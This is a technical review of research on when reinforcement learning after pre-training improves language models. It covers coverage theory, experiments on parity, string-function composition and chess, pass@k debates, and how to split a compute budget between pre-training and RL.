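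The proof uses a case with one good response among a vast number of others. An algorithm can either search blindly through parameter settings, which takes exponentially long, or keep sampling from the base model until the good response appears. Foster and colleagues also show that good coverage is enough for efficient learning, by giving an algorithm whose amount of generation grows only in proportion to the coverage coefficient. In RLVR, generation usually takes more compute than checking answers, since a check may only compare two numbers while a rollout can run to thousands of tokens.

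Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar result for policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. If the base model gives the correct response a probability $\alpha$, the number of rewards that RL needs grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. When the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow as $k^N$, where $N$ is the response length in tokens and $k$ is the vocabulary size.

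If a verifier checks every token as the model writes it, the number of guesses needed grows as $N \times k$ instead of exponentially. For a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of ten, that is 100 instead of 10 billion. With such step-by-step rewards, learning depends on the chance of getting each step right, $P$, rather than the chance of getting them all right, $P^T$. But few tasks have a reliable way to check each step.

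These theorems concern simplified models in which training adjusts only the last layer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, whereas a real mathematics problem has many solutions that reach the same answer. The exact rates may not hold for full-size models, but they depend on the base model's success rate in the same way as the simple step formula does.

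### Why predicting text produces coverage

Pre-training does not aim at coverage, and a low loss does not guarantee it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why next-token prediction tends to produce it anyway. Their measure, the coverage profile, compares the trained model $\hat\pi$ with the distribution $\pi_D$ that its training text came from:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

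A model's coverage profile is the share of responses in the data that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than in the data, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers and a verifier picks the best. If a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, and 1% of all responses in the data are at least $N/10$ times less likely under the model, best-of-N loses about 10 percentage points of accuracy.

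The logarithm in the pre-training loss explains this. If the model makes a response $N$ times too rare, its loss on that response rises by $\log N$, so a model with many severe omissions cannot have the lowest loss on its training data. Coverage also needs less data to improve than the loss on new text does. For example, an answer that occurs once in a million responses may never appear in the training set. If the model gives it zero probability, the expected loss is infinite, even though the model leaves only one response in a million uncovered.

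In Chen and colleagues' experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the avoidable part of the loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did when $N$ was large. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best one to sample from, and perhaps not always the best starting point for RL. Their proof covers only best-of-N, and they note that the role of coverage in methods such as GRPO is less well understood.

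### A task where RL succeeds and prediction stalls

Coverage indicates when RL can work, but not whether it would take less compute than more pre-training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task on which a little RL achieves what a great deal of further next-token prediction does not.

In the parity task, the model receives $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. Some training examples show only the final product (the short answer), and others show the running product after each number (the long answer). For the inputs −1, +1, −1, −1, the short answer is −1 and the long answer is −1, −1, +1, −1. The short answer is very hard to learn because the model must combine all the inputs in one step, and knowing only some of them doesn't help predict the result. The long answer is easy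 to learn because each step multiplies just two numbers.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 50-number problems, with long answers in only a quarter of the examples. After more than ten million examples, the models still did no better than chance when they chose the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). But they had already learned the long method, and when they sampled their answers instead, they wrote a long, correct answer a quarter of the time and a short guess otherwise, for an accuracy of 62.5%.

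Greedy decoding hides this ability unless long answers make up more than a third of the data. Let $p$ be their share.

1. The first token of a long answer is always the first input, $x_1$. A short answer matches $x_1$ half the time. So a fraction $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$ of all answers begin with $x_1$, and greedy decoding writes $x_1$.
2. Among the answers that begin with $x_1$, a fraction $2p/(1+p)$ continue and a fraction $(1-p)/(1+p)$ stop there.
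3. Continuing is the more probable choice only if $2p > 1-p$, which means $p > 1/3$.

At $p$ = 0.25, the model continues with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding stops after one token and its answer is right only half the time.

RL raises the share of long answers, because they are always right and short guesses are right only half the time. In the simplest version, the model generates answers, a verifier discards the wrong ones and the model trains on the rest. The share of long answers among those that remain is

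$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

so the odds of a long answer, $p/(1-p)$, double in every round. Starting from 25%, one round brings the share to 40%, which is past the threshold. Starting from 1% takes six rounds. In the experiments, accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to 100% almost at once, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the whole procedure is efficient unless long answers are exponentially rare in the data.

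Part of the contrast comes from greedy decoding. If the pre-trained model's sampled answers are right 62.5% of the time, a majority vote over 101 of them would be right more than 99% of the time. RL builds this correction into the model, while voting would have to repeat it for every question. The method was already in the pre-training data, so RL did not have to discover it.

RL also depends on pre-training having taught the model to write out its working. When Tsilivis and colleagues started RL too early, the answers grew longer but did not always become correct. They found the same limit in multiplication. When the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples showed full working, their models never learned the long method in pre-training, and RL could not make up for this.

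A test with a real language model gave a similar pattern. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on solutions to school arithmetic problems, with the reasoning removed from 95% of them. Fine-tuning alone levelled off at a lower accuracy than it reached when every solution included its reasoning. RL then closed the gap quickly, even when it began after only one pass through the fine-tuning data.

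### RL from early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues at Harvard directly measured how early RL starts to work. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. A common rule for efficient pre-training is to use about 20 billion tokens for a model of this size.

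The team trained several versions of each checkpoint until the versions stopped improving. One version went straight to RL with GRPO. Others had SFT on either one worked solution per problem or an average of 23, and the team then applied RL to these too. The training problems resembled either GSM8K or MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The base model had eight worked examples in its prompt and the RL model had none, so the gain is unlikely to reflect only a better answer format. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL beat SFT on one solution per problem and matched the standard SFT followed by RL, although it used no worked solutions in post-training.

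At the earliest checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved and others didn't, though they differed only in their random seed. The 18% comes from a favourable seed. With an unfavourable one, pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 fell, but the reward during training looked almost the same, so a developer watching the reward curve would have missed the failure. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens, which is a safer estimate of when RL becomes reliable on this task.

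The comparison with SFT changed when each problem had 23 worked solutions. SFT alone then beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. Direct RL is therefore most attractive when solutions are scarce. Bansal and colleagues regard one solution per problem as the more realistic case, because getting many good solutions usually requires expensive human work or a stronger model.

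### Relevant data matters more than size

MATH was harder for direct RL. It improved the model, but a gap to SFT followed by RL remained even after all 50 billion tokens. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, each of which meant pre-training a new model from scratch:

| Pre-training | Approximate compute | Effect on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 1 | Direct RL helps but trails SFT followed by RL |
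| 4 billion parameters, same 50 billion tokens | 4 | Higher scores before and after RL, but no larger gain from RL |
| 1 billion parameters, 10 billion extra mathematical tokens | 1.2 | Much larger gain from RL, which now matches SFT |

The compute column is based on the assumption that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. The extra data increased pre-training compute by about 20% on that basis, and it helped RL more than making the model four times as large did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more efficiently from RL, because Bansal's team compared only two sizes, and 50 billion tokens is less than the usual rule recommends for the larger one.

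The extra tokens were also unusually relevant, since they included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems. Pre-training on them partly did the work of SFT. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of text that resembles the target task than for the value of mathematical text in general.

More rollouts per problem did not make up for a weaker base model. Bansal and colleagues compared 5 rollouts per problem with 64, on easy problems and on hard ones that the model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Both settings reached similar final accuracy, but 5 rollouts usually needed less compute, especially on the hard problems. This is partly because smaller groups spread the same number of rollouts over more problems. At a success rate of 1 in 64, one group of 64 rollouts has a 63% chance of containing a success, while 64 rollouts in groups of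 five, spread over about 13 problems, yield about one group with a success on average.

The base model's pass@k on the test problems was the best predictor of its performance after RL. On both GSM8K and MATH, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, as coverage theory predicts. Measuring pass@k takes little compute, so developers can check it before they start RL.

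### What early RL does to the rest of the model

The order of training also affected how varied the model's successful answers were. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 kept rising but pass@32 fell slightly, whereas both rose when RL started directly from the same base checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so RL mainly made the model produce those solutions more reliably.

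SFT had already raised pass@32 a great deal before RL lowered it, and from 10 billion tokens onwards the two routes ended at similar levels, so the contrast between them is smaller than it sounds. The result still bears on the dispute over whether RL adds abilities, because it shows that a fall in pass@k can depend on the training that came before RL.

Direct RL left scores on six tests outside mathematics almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. To combine the strengths of both methods, the team computed an RL update and an SFT update at every step and applied their average. This gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint among methods with one solution per problem and preserved skills outside mathematics, but its pass@1 was lower than that of either direct RL or SFT.

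All of these experiments used small models, mathematics-heavy pre-training and one RL algorithm. DeepSeek pre-trained R1-Zero's base model on 3,700 times as many tokens as the 4-billion-token checkpoint, and R1-Zero solved AIME problems, which are far harder than school arithmetic.

The best point to start RL may be later than the earliest point at which it works. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL added most when the base model was only partly competent. When the model had limited exposure to fairly hard problems in pre-training, RL raised pass@128 on even harder problems by more than 22 points. With more exposure, RL added less, but the final model was better.

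## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

RL works only if the base model already succeeds occasionally, but whether it can take the model beyond what it could already do is a separate question. The answer affects how to divide a budget between pre-training and RL. If RL only concentrates probability on answers that the base model already gives occasionally, pre-training sets the ceiling, and further RL is wasted once the model gives those answers reliably. If RL can build abilities that the base model lacked, it can raise that ceiling. Shen and colleagues also conclude that it makes sense to invest in pre-training if RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, and in RL if it can discover new ones.

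### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

The best-known evidence that RL adds nothing new comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL by sampling many answers to each problem. The mathematical tests used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Other tests covered programming and questions about images.

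With one sample per problem, the RL models scored higher than the base models. As the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at pass@128.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a test 2% of the time. RL then lifts half of the problems to 90% and drops the other half to zero. On one problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and averaging over the problems gives:

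| Samples per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

RL has multiplied the model's accuracy by more than 20, but has also halved the number of problems it can ever solve.

If the pass@k curves cross, RL must have made the model worse at some problems, because raising the success rate on every problem even slightly would make the RL model's pass@k higher at every $k$. But the average can't show whether RL also made a few previously unsolvable problems solvable, since larger losses on other problems could hide those gains.

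Yue and colleagues therefore compared which problems each model solved. On AIME, the RL model solved almost no problems that the base model didn't also solve. They also measured how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model, and found that the base model was already likely to write answers like them. This second check is weaker evidence because it covered only two problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of samples. Imitation can bring in solutions from outside the model, whereas RL can only draw on the model's own attempts.

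Even if RL adds no new abilities, it could still improve models a lot by making existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. To close that gap, a trained model would have to reliably solve on the first try the problems that the base model solves at least once in 256 tries.

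### Lucky guesses and usable answers

A large number of samples also gives a model many chances to guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a probability task whose test set has only 30 possible answers. Guessing among them at random would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of its problems within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024.

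Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model was guessing, and read the reasoning behind its rarest correct answers. On GSM8K, the model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The pass@k curves also crossed on programming tasks, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing inflates pass@k in mathematics, but it doesn't fully account for the result.

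A correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A programmer with good unit tests can run the base model repeatedly and keep a program that passes. Someone who asks a question and can't check the reply gets one answer, which in the example above is wrong 98% of the time.

To measure this difference, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the fraction of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least $\tau$. In the example, Cover@0.2 is zero for the base model and 50% after RL. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure:

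$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \, d\tau$$

About 92% of the weight in pass@256 falls on success rates below 1%, so the metric almost entirely measures what a model can do only very unreliably.

The choice of measure affects the result. Dragoi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on five tasks from *OMEGA* (2025), a collection of generated mathematics problems, and tested it on unfamiliar variants. The starting model solved 1.1% of the problems with a success rate of at least 80%. GRPO raised this share to 12.0%, and a method designed to preserve variety raised it to 23.3%. On one of the tasks, the starting model still had the best pass@k at large $k$, but its lead vanished when problems needed a success rate of even 2.5% to count.

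### Why RL loses rare answers

In theory, RL with unlimited samples and a penalty for drifting from the base model would raise the success rate on every problem that the base model ever solves. In practice, RL can leave a model unable to solve some of these problems, which Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes to small groups of rollouts.

Reinforcement learning can make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves rarely but would probably solve given 256 attempts. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success, so they give GRPO no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make the model's outputs less varied. The model can stop producing the rare correct solution before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

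Zhou tested a remedy on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training program first draws eight answers to each problem from the original base model. If at least one is correct, it applies GRPO as usual. If none is, it only penalises the model for drifting from the base model on that problem. Across three random seeds, this improved both pass@1 and coverage at large $k$ compared with ordinary GRPO. So at least some of the narrowing comes from the training recipe, and developers can avoid that part.

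Simpler fixes had helped less. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the RL model as k grew. Sampling more randomly from the RL model closed only part of the gap.

Bansal and colleagues blame SFT, because in their experiments pass@32 fell only when SFT came before RL. This can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues' mathematical models went straight from pre-training to RL. Thirty-two samples may also be too few to reveal a loss, since the RL model in the worked example is still slightly ahead at 32.

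### Sharpening without any training

If RL mostly makes likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model should give much of the same benefit. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, then rescaling so the probabilities summed to one. An answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

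Developers already lower the sampling temperature to make likely tokens even likelier, but this can favour an opening that doesn't lead to the likeliest answer. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. If each token's probabilities are sharpened separately, the model samples the second opening 84% of the time, because its total probability is higher. If the probabilities of whole answers are sharpened instead, it samples the first opening 61% of the time, because that opening leads to the likeliest answer.

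No one can compute the sharpened distribution exactly, because it covers every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it in steps:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions using the base model's own probabilities. It always accepts the rewrite if the comparison favours it, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time.
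4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

The procedure uses no verifier and changes no parameters. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it gave these single-answer scores:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
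| GRPO on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On the mathematics test, lowering the temperature alone reproduced two-thirds of the gain from GRPO, and sharpening whole answers reproduced 87% of it. Sharpening whole answers also kept the base model's coverage at large $k$, but it generates about nine times as many tokens for every question, whereas RL uses most of its compute once, during training.

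This is good evidence that sharpening accounts for most of what a modest RL run does on familiar benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for longer RL runs or harder tasks, because the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, and the base model already solved between a quarter and half of the problems. On a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO barely improved the mathematics score, so GRPO was easy to beat there.

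### Building new skills from old ones

To find out whether RL can add a skill, researchers need to know what the model could do beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented 25 skills, each a function that transforms a string of text and has a meaningless name. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts each letter in quotation marks.

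An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned the individual functions by imitating correct worked examples. After that, its prompts no longer included the functions' definitions. In the second stage, the model practised either single functions or pairs such as func_15(func_16(x)), and the team tested it on functions it had not practised in that stage.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
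|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If it could also combine them, it would have solved about 73% of problems that required applying three in turn, but it solved almost none. It learned to combine functions only from RL on problems that combined two. Before that training, more than half of its errors on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination. Afterwards those errors disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were mistakes in a single function.

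The pass@k results were also the opposite of Yue and colleagues'. On five-function problems, the RL model's lead grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, where the starting model already had high pass@k, the lead shrank. Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks contain mostly problems of this easier kind, which give a model little incentive to learn anything new during RL.

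The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on the string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. A model that had not already learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so the transfer depended on earlier training.

A more sceptical reading is that training only on single functions in the first stage may have taught the model to stop after one, and RL may have partly undone this. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* addresses this kind of doubt with a small model whose entire pre-training data the researchers controlled. The model learned to rewrite strings of symbols, and RL then enabled it to solve problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more samples.

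Later experiments differ on how much a model must learn before RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on problems with three to five parts worked well if SFT had included some two-part problems. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had learned the individual skills. This may be compatible with Yuan and colleagues' results, because their model practised on two-part problems that it could already solve occasionally. A model that starts RL on longer problems may never earn a reward.

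The experiments agree more closely that practising isolated skills is not enough. In *OMEGA*, RL on separate mathematical skills seldom helped a model combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one fed into the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. Because the comparison model could already solve many of the chains, this is better evidence that combined problems make good training material than that RL created the ability to solve them.

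### Sudden learning after long failure

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the starting model could not do at all. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game about routing robots, into a programming language that no model had seen. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO also failed, because every rollout received zero reward.

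The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps this stopped helping, and the model still almost never passed every test. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

This is hard to describe as reranking answers the base model already gave, but it doesn't prove that the base model's success rate was exactly zero. With 768 rollouts per step, the model made about 350,000 attempts during the long plateau, enough to find a solution that turns up once in 100,000 tries. The model succeeded because partial credit moved it towards programs from which it could reach a full solution.

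The same recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero. In another experiment, models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL, they successfully combined features they had practised separately, such as moving boxes and gravity, in 60–70% of cases. Their success rate stayed near zero in situations that needed a different approach, such as perfectly repeating paths. Shen and colleagues saw a similar mixture in chess, where RL brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent on hard puzzles.

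A short run could miss such learning. If Sun and colleagues had stopped after 300 steps of the final phase, they would have concluded that RL could not solve the task. They also cite earlier work in which prolonged RL expanded what models could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly. But in Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@256 kept falling as training continued, so more steps do not help unless the tasks contain something new that the model can reach.

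### When reliability becomes a new ability

On long tasks, adding an ability becomes harder to distinguish from improving reliability. A 100-step task takes about 38,000 attempts per success at 90% reliability per step, but fewer than three at 99%. RL that only made each familiar step more reliable would therefore make a practically impossible task routine, and pass@256 would rise from near zero to nearly 100%.

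AI models now prove mathematical statements that had been open for decades. These results come from complete systems, so they do not reveal which stage supplied the ability. Pre-training teaches the known theorems and techniques, and RL can make a model better at choosing and carrying out each step. A large search, with a proof checker to identify correct proofs, can find one that the model would write only once in a million attempts. Karan and Du's experiment shows that extra computation while answering can sometimes substitute for RL.

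A novel proof doesn't settle whether RL added an ability. Its steps may all appear in the pre-training text, and the base model gives some probability to combinations it has never seen. To separate the contributions of pre-training and RL, researchers would have to run the same search, with the same budget and checker, on the base model and on versions that had received different amounts of RL. That comparison might be impossible to complete for a long proof, because a base model that got each of 1,000 steps right 90% of the time would need about 10⁴⁶ attempts to get the whole proof right.

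## How should a fixed compute budget be divided?

Developers have to split their compute between pre-training and RL even though researchers still dispute whether RL adds new abilities. The best split depends on how much each stage would improve performance per unit of added compute, as a toy model illustrates.

### A toy model

Both stages tend to give steady gains for each tenfold increase in compute, at least over a limited range. Let performance be

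$$R = a\log_{10} C_{\text{pre}} + b\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}}$$

where the two amounts of compute add up to a fixed budget $C$. Each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds $a$ to performance, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds $b$. If a fraction $s$ of the budget goes to RL, then

$$R = (a+b)\log_{10} C + a\log_{10}(1-s) + b\log_{10} s$$

The first term does not depend on $s$. The sum of the other two is highest where its derivative is zero, which means $b/s = a/(1-s)$, so the best share is

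$$s^* = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

At this share, an extra FLOP improves the model equally in either stage. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the best RL share is 25%. Ord's rough estimates imply the same three-to-one ratio, since he concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more pre-training compute would take a million times more RL compute.

The budget $C$ does not appear in the answer, so a developer with ten times the compute should keep the same split. Moderate errors are also cheap. For $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, a developer who chooses another share needs this much more compute to get the same performance:

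| RL share | Extra total compute needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 73% |

Multiplying RL's efficiency by a constant does not change the best share. If better software let RL do the same work with half the FLOPs, the RL term would become $b\log_{10}(2C_{\text{RL}})$, which is only a constant more than before. The same split would still be best, and the developer would get a better model from it. For the same reason, the small number of bits in each RL reward is an argument for a small RL share only if it lowers the slope $b$.

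### What moves the share

In practice, $a$ and $b$ change during training and differ between projects. A few variations on the toy case show how much this can matter:

| Situation | $a$ | $b$ | Best RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Pre-training returns halve as the loss nears its floor | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| A better RL algorithm doubles the slope | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| RL returns halve near the top of the sigmoid | 3 | 0.5 | 14% |
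| RL helps with only half of the tasks that matter | 3 | 0.5 | 14% |
| The base model is too weak for RL to work | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The two slopes also affect each other, because a better base model learns faster from RL. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) stresses that returns to RL depend on how the base model and the training problems fit together, as well as on compute, and finds that the best RL settings change with the budget. It is better to cover more problems when there is only enough compute for a few updates, and to draw more rollouts per problem when there is enough for more updates. A developer who measures $b$ with poor settings will therefore underestimate it and give RL too little compute.

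### Thirty-six ways to train a chess model

To find the real slopes, researchers need many pre-training runs of different lengths, each followed by RL. With large language models this would be prohibitively expensive, so Shen and colleagues used chess, where small models can already play reasonably well and a program can check every move. Their models went through the usual stages:

1. **Pre-training.** Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special cases such as check. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, and the full corpus has 54 billion.
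2. **SFT.** The models learned to write out several possible continuations before committing to one. A separate 200-million-parameter model proposed the continuations for each puzzle, and the training answer was the best of them. This reasoning consists entirely of chess moves, with no words.
3. **RL.** The models practised on 62,300 puzzles, with GRPO and eight rollouts per puzzle. Each puzzle has one correct line of play. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if every move the model makes matches that line, and 0 otherwise.

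The team removed games from the pre-training data if they passed through the starting position of a puzzle. It then pre-trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, stopping at different points and running RL from each one for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This gave 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

To put both stages on one scale, Shen and colleagues estimated FLOPs from the number of parameters $N$. A pre-training token takes about $6N$ FLOPs. A token in an RL rollout takes $10N$: $2N$ to generate it, $2N$ to compute its probability under the reference model, and $6N$ to update the policy. By this count, an RL token takes 1.7 times as much compute as a pre-training token.

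For a given total budget, the team could now compare a long pre-training run followed by brief RL with a shorter one followed by more RL. At small budgets, the best split put nearly all the compute into pre-training, because extra RL could not make up for a weaker starting model. The best RL share rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

These shares are for pass@1, and the pass@16 results differed. RL raised the smallest model's pass@16 quickly at first and then slowly. For the larger models, RL barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, so more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

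The SFT recipe may have made RL look more valuable. The team chose to train on written-out continuations because this gave larger models a higher pass@16 than training on answers alone, but it also gave a lower pass@1. Some of the later pass@1 gain from RL may therefore have only made up for that difference. The team also found that it had omitted an intended change to how the models encode position in long sequences. Correcting this improved SFT, especially for small models, so the omission could affect comparisons between model sizes.

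### A joint law for both stages

Shen and colleagues next fitted a formula that predicts pass@1 for combinations they had not trained:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$T$ is the number of pre-training tokens, $L$ is the pre-training loss and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOPs. When $C_{\text{RL}}$ equals $C_{\text{ref}}$, the last term is zero, so $f$ is the pass@1 that a model reaches after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL. The slope $g$ is the gain in pass@1 from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For example, if $f$ is 24% and $g$ is 4 percentage points, the formula predicts a pass@1 of 20% after 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 16% after 10¹⁸.

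The formula uses a straight line instead of the sigmoid RL curve because most runs ended before their gains levelled off. The team fitted it to fairly hard puzzles because the larger models were already close to their limit on easy ones.

The first part depends only on the loss:

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

The table compares this with a second, rougher fit for pass@1 before RL:

| Pre-training loss | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL |
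|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

A small improvement in predicting human moves thus goes with a large improvement in solving puzzles. The loss also predicted performance better after more RL. The rank correlation between loss and pass@1 had a magnitude of 0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL and 0.99 after 10²⁰.

The slope $g$ rises linearly with $\log T$ and $\log N$. Ten times more pre-training tokens add about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times more parameters add roughly one point or less. Pre-training therefore raises the level a model reaches with a given amount of RL and also increases the gain from further RL.

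For a model of fixed size, the toy formula still gives the best share if one ignores the small cost of SFT, but $a$ and $b$ are no longer constants:

$$a = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \log_{10} T} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial \log_{10} T}\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad b = g(N,T)$$

As pre-training continues, $b$ rises because the slope gets steeper, and the first term of $a$ eventually shrinks because the loss approaches a floor. Both changes shift the best split towards RL. The second term of $a$ favours pre-training, because a steeper slope helps more when the model gets more RL.

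How fast the loss approaches its floor depends on the subject. In chess, training on ten times as many tokens removed about 79% of the loss due to limited data. The standard estimate for language implies about 48%. Other things being equal, returns to pre-training should last longer in language, and the best RL share should rise more slowly than in chess.

Shen and colleagues used the law to search for the best split at total budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs. The RL share, measured at the budget where each model size first became the best choice, rose from about 20% for 50 million parameters to 28% for 680 million. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed close to the usual rule for pre-training alone, so planning for RL gave no clear reason to train a smaller model for longer.

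These percentages are approximate because performance changes little near the best split, as in the toy model. A range of shares came within half a point of the best predicted score. That whole range moved upward as compute grew, so the trend is better supported than any single percentage.

The team also tested the law on runs it had left out of the fit. The typical error was 1.9 points of pass@1 when the law also had to predict the loss, and 1.0 when it used the measured loss. When the team left out every 680-million-parameter run, the error for those runs rose to 4.8 points. With an error that large, the law cannot reliably rank splits that differ by half a point, although part of the error would affect all splits alike and so would not change which one is best.

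Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate a ceiling. The fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with a lower pre-training loss generally had higher ones. If this holds more widely, no amount of extra RL would let a poorly pre-trained model catch up with a well pre-trained one of the same size.

### How RL changed individual moves

Chess also let the team see which moves RL made more likely. For each position, they had the model write 128 reasoning traces, each followed by a probability for every legal move, and averaged each move's probability across the traces.

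They first tested whether RL merely sharpens the SFT policy, as Karan and Du's sampling method does by raising every probability to the same power. For a 50-million-parameter model after 750 steps of RL, the best single power was 1.35, but it closed only 17% of the gap between the SFT and RL policies. Even a separate power for each position closed a median of 49% of the gap. RL did sharpen the policy on average, but it also changed the model's ranking of moves.

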